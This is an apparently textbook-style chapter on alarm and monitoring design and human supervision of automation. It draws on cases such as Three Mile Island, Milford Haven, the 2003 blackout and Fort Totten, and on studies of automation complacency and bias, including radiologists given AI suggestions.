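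### Ground proximity warning

In *controlled flight into terrain*, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle without realising it is there. On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 was approaching Miami and trying to work out why a landing-gear indication looked wrong. They did not notice that the autopilot had disconnected, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades, killing more than 100 people. Young (2025) writes in *80 Years of Aviation Safety* that this accident and others led airlines to begin installing ground proximity warning systems voluntarily, and that the FAA made them compulsory for US airlines in 1974.

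The engineer Don Bateman developed the system in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It used a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground below, and sounded a warning such as "sink rate" or "pull up" when the aircraft was descending too fast or the ground was rising too fast. NBAA, the American trade association for business aviation, reports that large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal accidents of this kind a year before the mandate and 2 a year in the mid-1970s.

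Early ground proximity warning systems relied on a radar altimeter, which points downwards and cannot detect a mountain ahead. They gave 20 seconds' warning or less, which was sometimes too little to clear a steep slope. They could also sound when an aircraft was passing safely over a ridge, because the ground below was rising quickly. Unwanted warnings made pilots distrust the equipment. A threshold that gave earlier warnings would also have produced more false ones. No setting could solve both problems, because the altimeter data could not distinguish a ridge safely below from a mountain in the way.

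Honeywell's enhanced ground proximity warning system, introduced in 1996, compared the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of terrain, obstacles and runways, so it could warn of ground that the aircraft had not yet reached. In signal detection terms, the redesign increased discriminability instead of moving the threshold. In March 2000 the FAA required such equipment, known generally as terrain awareness and warning systems, on turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats, and gave operators five years to install it.

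NBAA cites an Airbus study in which the rate of these accidents among airlines fell by 89%, from 0.18 per million flight hours in 1999 to 0.02 in 2019. The new warnings probably caused much of the decline, but not all of it. Navigation displays improved over the same period, and an international task force that the Flight Safety Foundation set up in 1992 distributed checklists and training on how to avoid and escape terrain.

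False alerts persisted. Around 2006, FlightGlobal reported that the UK Civil Aviation Authority had found British crews could expect about 26 terrain alerts per million flights. False alerts were seven times as common as genuine ones, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 12.5%. The regulator feared that crews might react more slowly to a real alert and use up the safety margin built into the equipment.

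Bateman answered that errors in the stored map caused about two-thirds of unwanted warnings, and that free updates would remove them. If that proportion held for British flights, full updating would cut false alerts from seven per genuine alert to just over two, so about 30% of alerts would be genuine. In *Indispensable Upgrades* (2008), Bateman wrote that many airlines had never updated the map since acquiring the equipment, and that more than half of the 18,000 large jets carrying Honeywell's system did not feed it satellite positions directly. His estimates are not independent, because he worked for the manufacturer.

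Old software could also cause missed alerts. In 2006 an Airbus A319 descending towards Zacatecas in Mexico hit power lines about a kilometre short of the runway, and the crew received no alert. Bateman calculated that current software and direct satellite positioning would have given them more than 30 seconds' warning.

The alerts behind the British ratio were rare, at 26 per million flights, or one in about 38,000. A pilot who made 600 flights a year would wait more than 60 years, on average, to hear one. The students in the gauge experiment, by contrast, heard a false alarm almost every minute. Pilots who hardly ever hear an alert have little chance to learn from experience to ignore it, even if most alerts are false. The number of false alarms each person hears therefore probably matters as well as the PPV.

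Airlines also train pilots to act on the warning before they diagnose it. As Young describes it, the captain disconnects the autopilot, applies full thrust and pitches the nose up 20 degrees before the crew check whether they are clear of the ground. This procedure makes sense because an unnecessary climb does little harm and 30 seconds may be too short to determine whether the alert is genuine.

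### A sepsis alert with a different fault

Hospitals have tried similar warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment matters. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model sold to many American hospitals by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. The test covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

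At the tested threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. Its PPV was therefore 12%, almost the same as that of the British terrain alerts. Terrain alerts have a low PPV because the danger is extremely rare, whereas sepsis occurred in nearly 7% of stays, so a good detector could have had a much higher PPV. This model detected only 33% of the sepsis cases and gave false alarms in 17% of the other stays, for a d′ of about 0.5. Lowering the threshold would have detected more cases but flagged an even larger share of stays.

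Clinicians had often recognised the illness already. The model correctly flagged only 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, about one such patient for every 38 stays it flagged. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an early version in one hospital, not sepsis alerts in general.

### Graded alarms and second checks

An alarm with a single threshold gives the same signal for a reading just above the limit and one far above it. Swets and colleagues point out that a designer can set two or three thresholds when there is a choice of actions. A *graded alarm* uses them to give a mild signal for weak evidence and an urgent one for strong evidence.

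The monitor with a PPV of 1% could sound a caution at its present threshold and a warning at the stricter one from the table's second row. In a million cases it would give about 550 warnings, of which 17% would be true, and about 9,550 cautions, of which only 8 would be true. An operator could treat every warning as an emergency and answer a caution by glancing at a gauge. An operator who learned to ignore cautions would miss those 8 dangers, so the arrangement works only if checking a caution takes little enough effort that people keep doing it.

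Terrain warnings use two levels. The crew hears "caution, terrain" about 60 seconds before a predicted impact and an instruction to pull up at about 30 seconds. The extra half-minute lets them look at the terrain display and correct the flight path before they need an emergency climb. Experiments have not settled how much graded alarms help in general, and Wickens and Colcombe did not resolve the question for traffic alerts.

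A *second-stage check* applies another test to the cases flagged by the first. In breast screening, a suspicious X-ray leads to further imaging or a biopsy before any treatment. Suppose the 10,098 alarms from the first monitor go through a second test with the same 99% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate. It confirms 98 of the 99 true alarms and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. About half of the remaining alarms are then true, but one more danger is missed in the million cases.

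This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If a blocked pipe causes a false reading on one pressure sensor, a second sensor on the same pipe will give the same false reading. A second test that measures something different is therefore usually more useful than a better sensor of the same type.

The second stage is often a person who reviews the alarms, about one in a hundred of which is a real danger. Dangers are far more common among the alarms than among all cases, but still rare enough to make her reluctant to report one. If the monitor flags 99 of 100 dangers and she recognises 80% of those, together they detect 79.

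## Alarm floods and silent failures

A person who reviews alarms needs a working monitor and enough time to read each alarm. In an *alarm flood*, alarms arrive faster than operators can handle them. In a *silent failure*, a monitor stops detecting danger without the operators knowing. Operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, faced both an alarm flood and a misleading indicator for a failed valve.

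### Three Mile Island, 1979

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut itself down within eight seconds. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

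A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in 1979, found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Nothing on the panel showed the valve's actual position.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The computer printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, losing some of the record.

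Some of the signals would have revealed the leak. At 4:11 an alarm indicated high water in the sump of the containment building, where the escaping water was collecting. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure stated that 200°F meant an open valve. But that pipe had often been close to 200°F before the accident because of a small leak, so the shift supervisor was used to high readings. He attributed this one to heat left over from the valve's brief opening.

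The operators also misread the water level. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The level in one tank was rising, and the operators had been trained to treat this as a sign of too much water, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

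The alarm flood therefore explains only part of the accident. Fewer alarms would have made the sump alarm easier to notice, but the operators would still have had a misleading light and training that led them towards the wrong diagnosis. The Commission criticised the alarm system, the light and the training.

The alarm problem also predated the accident. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. A control room operator complained to his superiors after an incident in April 1978, but the utility took no corrective action. One shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit. A new alarm on such a panel appears among dozens that operators are already used to seeing lit.

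### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the affected units during the morning but kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours after the trouble began, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from the unit and exploded, injuring 26 people.

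One vessel's outlet valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel until it reached the pipework leading to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. That pipework was designed for gas, and a corroded section broke.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a 1997 report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. The control system had 2,040 alarms, 87% of them labelled high priority, so the label did little to help the operators choose between them. According to the report's summary, the screens also gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

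The operators had hours to find the closed valve, and the alarm flood peaked only at the end. The flood probably made them miss their last chance to prevent the explosion. They had missed earlier chances because of the false valve indication and the lack of an overview.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

After Milford Haven, industry bodies wrote guidance on designing alarm systems as a whole. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a group of industrial companies, published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009 and the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014. EEMUA's guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), which brings its terms into line with the standards and covers remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

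An alarm, narrowly defined, signals a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that a pump has started as planned is useful, but it belongs in a log.

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, collects numerical targets from ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. An operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes on average, because it takes about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading return to normal. An average of more than two in that time is considered poor. A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The system should be in flood less than 1% of the time. Even if the two Milford Haven operators had split their alarms equally, each would have received them at about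 12 times the rate that defines a flood.

Real plants have been far from these targets. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note from a British professional body, compares EEMUA's recommendations with typical figures from industry:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
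| Alarms lit continuously | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Share ranked high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The peak alarm rate matters more than the average. Operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and the IChemE Safety Centre observes that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful. A plant could meet the daily target of 144 alarms even if all 144 came within one hour. The Energy Institute estimates that operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute soon abandon the alarm list and look for the cause some other way.

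The targets are rules of thumb for large process plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. The ten-minute figure is an assumed time for a typical problem, and many problems are not typical.

### Reviewing every alarm

The standards call the main remedy *rationalisation*. A team of operators and engineers goes through the alarms one by one and records why each exists, what the operator should do about it, how quickly, and what happens if the operator does nothing. If nobody can name an action, the team removes the alarm. Otherwise, it uses the answers to set the alarm's priority. The recommended target is about 80% of alarms at low priority, 15% at medium and 5% at high, so that a high-priority alarm stands out.

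A full review takes a lot of work, so many plants begin with the few alarms that sound most often. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity. One sounded 921 times in a week, close to the recommended weekly total of about 1,000 for an operator's whole panel. Alarms like this often *chatter*, switching on and off as a reading hovers around its limit. An engineer could stop the 10-bar pressure alarm from chattering by adding a *deadband*, so that it clears only when the pressure falls below, say, 9.7 bar. She could also add a short delay to keep momentary spikes from triggering it.

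The petrochemical plant removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The number of continuously lit alarms fell from 30 to eight, within the recommended limit. The average alarm rate fell by only 26%, from ten every ten minutes to about seven, still seven times the target. Removing alarms that rarely sound makes a panel easier to understand but does little to lower the alarm rate.

Some alarms are useful only in certain situations. Low flow through a pump is a problem when the pump should be running, but it is expected after an operator has switched the pump off. Engineers can program the system to suppress the alarm in that case. An operator can also *shelve* an alarm, which hides it for a limited time, for instance while a technician replaces a faulty sensor. The time limit matters because a shelved alarm is a deliberate silent failure, and the operator on the next shift may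 not know about it.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors produce alarms at rates that would be considered poor in a refinery. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear about 2.6 alarms every ten minutes from those beds alone.

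Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six serious disturbances of heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

The equipment already held much of the information needed to reject the false alarms. The nurses could identify many of them by looking at all seven available views of the heart's electrical activity, or by checking the patient's blood pressure. A steady pulse on the pressure trace, for example, shows that an alarm for a stopped heart is false. Drew and colleagues recommended that manufacturers use more of the available signals. They also blamed local settings. The hospital had changed the alert for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, from the manufacturer's default of a silent message to a beep, so patients who had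 the condition permanently could set it off again and again.

In hospitals, the cry-wolf effect is part of what clinicians call *alarm fatigue*, which both false and irrelevant alarms cause. Drew and colleagues describe a hospital patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

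More recent counts vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (2023) reports 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days, or about 980 per occupied bed per day. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (2024) reports about 123 per bed per day in ordinary surgical and medical units, and 142 to 157 in temporary COVID-19 units. The San Francisco rate of 187 excludes silent messages. If Drew and colleagues had included them, it would have been about 1,250, which is higher than the 980 reported in 2023.

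In the 2023 study, staff acted on only 5% of the alarms. That is still about 49 alarms per bed per day, so a hospital could not solve the problem by turning the monitors off. Some of the other 95% may have been nuisance alarms rather than false ones.

Staff seem to cope partly by prioritizing the most urgent alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025) covers three Swedish emergency departments, where staff confirmed the most urgent alarms after a median of 11 seconds and the next level after 132 seconds. When the total rose by 128 alarms an hour, staff took about one second longer to confirm the most urgent alarms and about 27 seconds longer to confirm the next level. The small delay for the most urgent alarms is encouraging, but a nurse can confirm an alarm without examining the patient.

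### The 2003 blackout

Shortly after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stalled and stopped producing new alarms. Nothing on the operators' screens showed the fault. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed what followed in its final report (2004).

At 2:32 a neighbouring company phoned about a high-voltage line that had briefly switched off and on again. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm about it. At 2:41 the main server failed, and a backup took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm software. The backup failed 13 minutes later. An automatic page alerted the computer staff to the server failures, and they restarted the main server at 3:08. Alarms were still not arriving, but the staff thought they had fixed the problem and did not check with the operators.

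Three major lines sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall, and failed at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. It took the operators until about 3:42, nearly an hour and a half after the stall, to realise that their alarms had stopped. At 4:06 another major line failed and set off cascading failures across the northeastern United States and Ontario. Within about seven minutes, some 50 million people had lost power.

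The regional grid coordinator might have caught the problem. It had software that estimated the state of the network every few minutes, but an analyst had switched off the automatic trigger while correcting an error and forgotten to switch it back on. For much of the afternoon, two organisations were therefore monitoring the same grid with tools that did not work.

The Task Force also blamed the overgrown trees and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own network, so a working alarm would not have guaranteed a different outcome, but it would have given the operators up to an hour to act after the first line failed. The Task Force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the cascade.

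The operators had taken the alarm's silence as evidence of safety, but it is evidence only if the alarm is running, and they had no routine way to check that.

### The track circuit and Fort Totten

Railways had dealt with this problem in the nineteenth century. In a *track circuit*, a power source at one end of a section of track sends a current along the rails to a relay, an electrically operated switch, at the other end. While current reaches the relay, the signals can show that the section is clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current takes that shorter path, and the relay drops, turning the signals red.

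A dead battery, a cut wire or a broken rail also stops the current, so any of these makes the section appear occupied. Trains stop unnecessarily, and someone investigates. Engineers call this design *fail-safe* because a fault produces the safe state. An ordinary alarm, by contrast, sends a signal only when there is danger, so a cut wire looks the same as safe conditions.

The principle protects against a missing signal but not against a false one. On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train stopped near Fort Totten station in a section whose track circuit failed to detect it. The automatic control system treated the track as empty and commanded the following train to run at up to 55 miles an hour. The operator of the following train applied the emergency brake too late to prevent a collision, which killed nine people.

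The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2010 that the circuit's electronic modules, which sent a coded signal through the rails, had begun to generate a stray signal as well. The stray signal reached the receiver without passing along the rails and resembled the real one closely enough to keep the relay energised. The section would therefore appear empty even when a train completely shorted the rails. The problem had existed since workers replaced a component of the circuit five days earlier. The system had also lost other trains there, but they were moving fast enough to coast into the next section, where it detected them again.

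The control centre's computer generated alarms when a track circuit behaved strangely, but there were so many that controllers routinely acknowledged them and did nothing else. The NTSB found that the number of alarms had made them ineffective. The alarm for the faulty section near Fort Totten looked like all the others, and with so many alarms the controllers did not notice that a detector had failed. FirstEnergy's operators had the opposite problem, with too few alarms to notice a danger.

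The Metro also had a warning in 2005, when trains nearly collided near Rosslyn station after another track circuit failed to detect a train. Engineers then developed a better test, in which a technician lays a metal conductor across the rails at several points in a section and checks that the circuit registers a train each time. The NTSB found that the Metro had never used the test routinely across the system, and named this among the causes of the later collision.

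### Testing a monitor while nothing is wrong

The Rosslyn test is a good model because it simulates the danger itself and checks the whole chain of detection. A test that covers less can miss the fault, as happened when FirstEnergy's computer staff confirmed only that a server was running again.

The frequency of testing matters as much as its thoroughness. Suppose the 10-bar pressure alarm fails silently once in ten years on average, and a technician tests it once a year. Each failure lasts about half a year before a test reveals it, so the alarm is out of service about 5% of the time. With monthly tests, that falls to about 0.4%. If the alarm detects 99 of every 100 dangers when it is working, it detects about 94 overall with yearly testing and between 98 and 99 with monthly testing. Spending the same money on a more accurate sensor could add at most one detection per 100 dangers.

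Computers can test themselves far more often. A *watchdog timer* is a separate counter that a program must reset every few seconds. If the program stalls, the counter reaches zero and restarts the computer or sounds an alarm. But if the operating system resets the timer instead of the alarm software, the timer won't run out when only the alarm software stalls. FirstEnergy's automatic server checks worked, but they detected the server's failure 27 minutes after the alarm software had stopped, and they alerted the computer staff rather than the people watching the grid. A better arrangement would send a test alarm through the software every minute and display a warning on the operators' own screens if it failed to arrive.

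The right response to a failed self-test depends on whether the process has a safe state. A railway can stop its trains, but a power company cannot cut off a city because its alarm software has stalled, and a patient's condition can change while a monitor is down. Without a safe state, the monitor can only signal that it has failed, and people have to take over the monitoring until someone repairs it.

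### Voting and shared failures

Another defence is *two-out-of-three voting*, in which three separate channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, monitor for the same danger, and the alarm sounds when at least two detect it. If one channel fails to detect the danger, the other two can still trigger the alarm, and a false detection by a single channel is not enough to set it off.

Suppose each channel misses 1% of dangers. The system misses a danger when exactly two channels miss it or when all three do. If p is the miss rate of one channel and the channels fail independently, the probability is

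3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The system misses about 3 dangers in 10,000, where a single channel would miss 100.

Channels rarely fail independently, though. They may share a power supply, a software error or a technician who calibrates all three wrongly on the same morning. Suppose a tenth of each channel's misses come from causes that affect all three at once. All three then miss together with probability 0.001. The remaining miss rate of each channel is 0.009, which adds

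3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.0002

The total is about 0.0012, four times what it would be if the channels failed independently. Shared causes account for about four-fifths of the system's misses, even though they produce only a tenth of each channel's misses.

Other voting arrangements reduce misses but increase false alarms, or the reverse, much as changing a threshold does. In the table, each channel is also assumed to give a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases.

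| Channels needed for an alarm | Misses, independent | Misses, a tenth shared | False alarms, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 2% |
| 2 of 2 | 2% | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it reduces both false alarms and misses. If a tenth of misses are shared, however, adding channels of the same kind could not bring the miss rate below 0.1%. As with a second-stage check, channels that measure different things help more. In intensive care, for example, a loose chest electrode does not disturb the blood pressure trace. FirstEnergy's backup server, by contrast, was a second machine that inherited the stalled program from the first.

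The shared fraction is also the hardest number in the calculation to estimate. Shared failures are so rare that a plant may run for decades without having enough of them to measure the fraction, so engineers have to rely on judgement and on experience from similar equipment.

Voting also produces alarms, because the system has to report when one channel disagrees with the other two so that someone can repair it. Self-tests and watchdogs add further reports. In the Swedish emergency departments, 85% of all alarms were technical, meaning they concerned the equipment rather than the patient. At San Francisco, a prolonged noisy signal could make the monitor suspend detection of every abnormal heart rhythm, including lethal ones. The monitor signalled this with a continuous foghorn tone, in units where each bed already produced 187 audible alarms a day. A report that monitoring has stopped therefore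 needs the same review as any other alarm, with a named person who must act on it and a priority based on what could go undetected in the meantime.

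## How people supervise automation that is usually right

An automated monitor can pass every self-test and still give a wrong result. The supervisor then has to notice the mistake, usually while doing other work and after the monitor has been right for a long time. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people do this, at first mostly in simulated cockpits and more recently with radiologists.

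### Complacency and competing tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that reliable automation makes people worse at catching its failures. Forty people used a simplified flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They manually kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel, and they watched engine gauges that an automated routine also monitored. The routine dealt with most malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the rest.

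For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, and it handled either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine detected roughly 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose routine kept changing. Participants gave the constant routine little scrutiny even when it missed nearly half of all malfunctions.

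When other participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Detection suffered when steering and fuel management competed for their attention. This doesn't fit well with the idea that automation simply makes people lazy or bored, since people who only watched the gauges had more reason to be bored.

Failures were still frequent in that experiment, with at least two every ten minutes. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman used an automated routine that failed only once in a half-hour session. Only about half of the people with several tasks noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it if it came late in the session. Nearly everyone noticed when monitoring was their only task. Most supervisors see failures at work far less often than once every half hour.

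### Omission and commission errors

Complacency concerns how much people check, whereas *automation bias* concerns the decisions they make. It takes two forms. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows the automation's wrong advice without checking it, or despite other evidence that it is wrong.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known comparison of people with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the procedure. Eighty students steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave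 a wrong instruction for six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
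| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of those events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and only one followed none. They still did better overall because the aid was usually right. The aid is therefore worth using if all the events matter equally, but not if the ones it gets wrong are the dangerous ones.

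The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, estimating on average that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. (Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship, but the correlations in her table are negative.) The strongest predictor of following wrong instructions was the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

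Professional pilots made the same mistake in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

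Skitka's experiment compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. It could not show whether people would defer any less to a fallible colleague, so it did not establish her conclusion that automation bias is unique to automated settings. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compared advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from people. The 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated, after being given a prediction from one of these supposed sources. Half of the predictions were wrong. Participants agreed with an average of 17.9 of the 40 wrong predictions when the source was an AI and 16.7 when it was human. Overall agreement did not differ significantly between the two sources.

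They also concluded that people used the guidance strategically, because people agreed with correct predictions much more often than with wrong ones. But anyone who can judge the faces fairly well would do that without guidance. In an earlier study without guidance, people were right about 67% of the time, so they would have agreed with about 27 of the 40 correct predictions and 13 of the 40 wrong ones without seeing them. With AI guidance, the figures were 30.5 and 17.9. The guidance seems to have added about four agreements in 40, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

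### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experts resist bad advice in their own field. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that help doctors decide whether a patient needs further tests. A system that the radiologists believed to be an AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

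| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. Wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists somewhat less often, but even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), got more than half of those cases wrong.

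The researchers simulated the AI and chose its errors, so these figures do not measure how often a real product misleads radiologists. An error rate of 30% is also high, and a reader who had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row had some reason to expect better. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that nobody read the mammograms without the AI. Some of the 12 cases may have been difficult anyway.

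A later pilot study, which did include unaided readings, found the same effect with a commercial AI instead of a simulated one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median hit rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

But the size of this effect may depend on the test set. The AI judged 20 of the 60 cases negative, and 14 of those contained cancer. In ordinary screening, almost every case that an AI judges negative is cancer-free, so a reader is right to find a negative result reassuring. A reader who did the same in this experiment would miss many of those 14 cancers.

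False alarms had a less predictable effect. In the same study, readers with the AI became better at clearing healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged. The researchers suggest that false suggestions may be easy to dismiss. However, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers of brain scans were swayed by them. When the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of scans that these readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

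### Where the attention goes

In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process. A supervisor has several tasks and limited attention. When the automation keeps performing well, she shifts attention from it to the tasks she must do herself. Usually nothing bad happens, which encourages her to check even less. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not remove them.

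Their account covers two ways of following wrong advice. The supervisor may never look at the gauge that contradicts it, or she may look but fail to take in what it shows because she already believes the advice. The difference matters to designers because moving the gauge to a better place could help only with the first.

The mammography pilot study tracked readers' eyes and found signs that they both looked less and became less willing to report what they saw. For cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI, and their fixations were about 0.02 seconds shorter. These changes are small compared with the drop in the hit rate, which fell by nearly half. The averages could hide a few spots that readers skipped, but many readers may have looked at a cancer and decided not to report it. In signal detection terms, the AI's failure to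 flag a cancer would then have raised their threshold for reporting it.

### When checking less is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experimenters were calling people complacent merely because they missed failures. A supervisor with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, so even one who divided her attention perfectly would miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the supervisor should have checked the automation and then show that she checked it less often. Moray and Inagaki thought most experimenters had done neither.

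A simple model gives an idea of how often she should check. Suppose the automation fails λ times an hour on average, and each failure lasts until she finds it. A check costs her c in lost time on other work, and an undiscovered failure costs k an hour. If she checks every T hours, a failure goes undiscovered for T/2 hours on average, so her total cost per hour is

c/T + λkT/2

This is lowest when

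T = √(2c / λk)

Suppose an automated system fails once in 100 hours, and an hour of undiscovered failure is as bad as the effort of making 200 checks. The operator should then check the system once an hour, and she will take about half an hour to find a failure. If engineers make the system 100 times more reliable, she should check only once every ten hours, and she will take about five hours to find a failure even though she is checking as often as she should.

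Skitka's experiment can illustrate how a little neglect can produce many misses. A gauge that entered the red zone stayed there for only ten seconds. A student who glanced at the gauges every ten seconds would catch every such event, while one who glanced every 17 seconds would catch 10 out of 17, or 59%, which is the share of unannounced events that students with the aid actually caught. It is hard to call a glance every 17 seconds careless when only six unannounced events occurred in more than an hour and the joystick also needed constant attention.

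The objection is weaker for commission errors. A student told to respond to a gauge could check the instruction by looking at the gauge, which she knew was accurate. She also believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong. Ignoring the gauge made sense only if she cared very little about being right, which is possible for a student earning course credit but not for a pilot deciding whether to shut down an engine.

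The 1993 results are also hard to reconcile with a purely rational account, because a supervisor who adjusted her checking to the failure rate would have watched the poor routine much more closely than the good one. But the participants did not know the failure rates in advance and may not have had enough experience to learn them.

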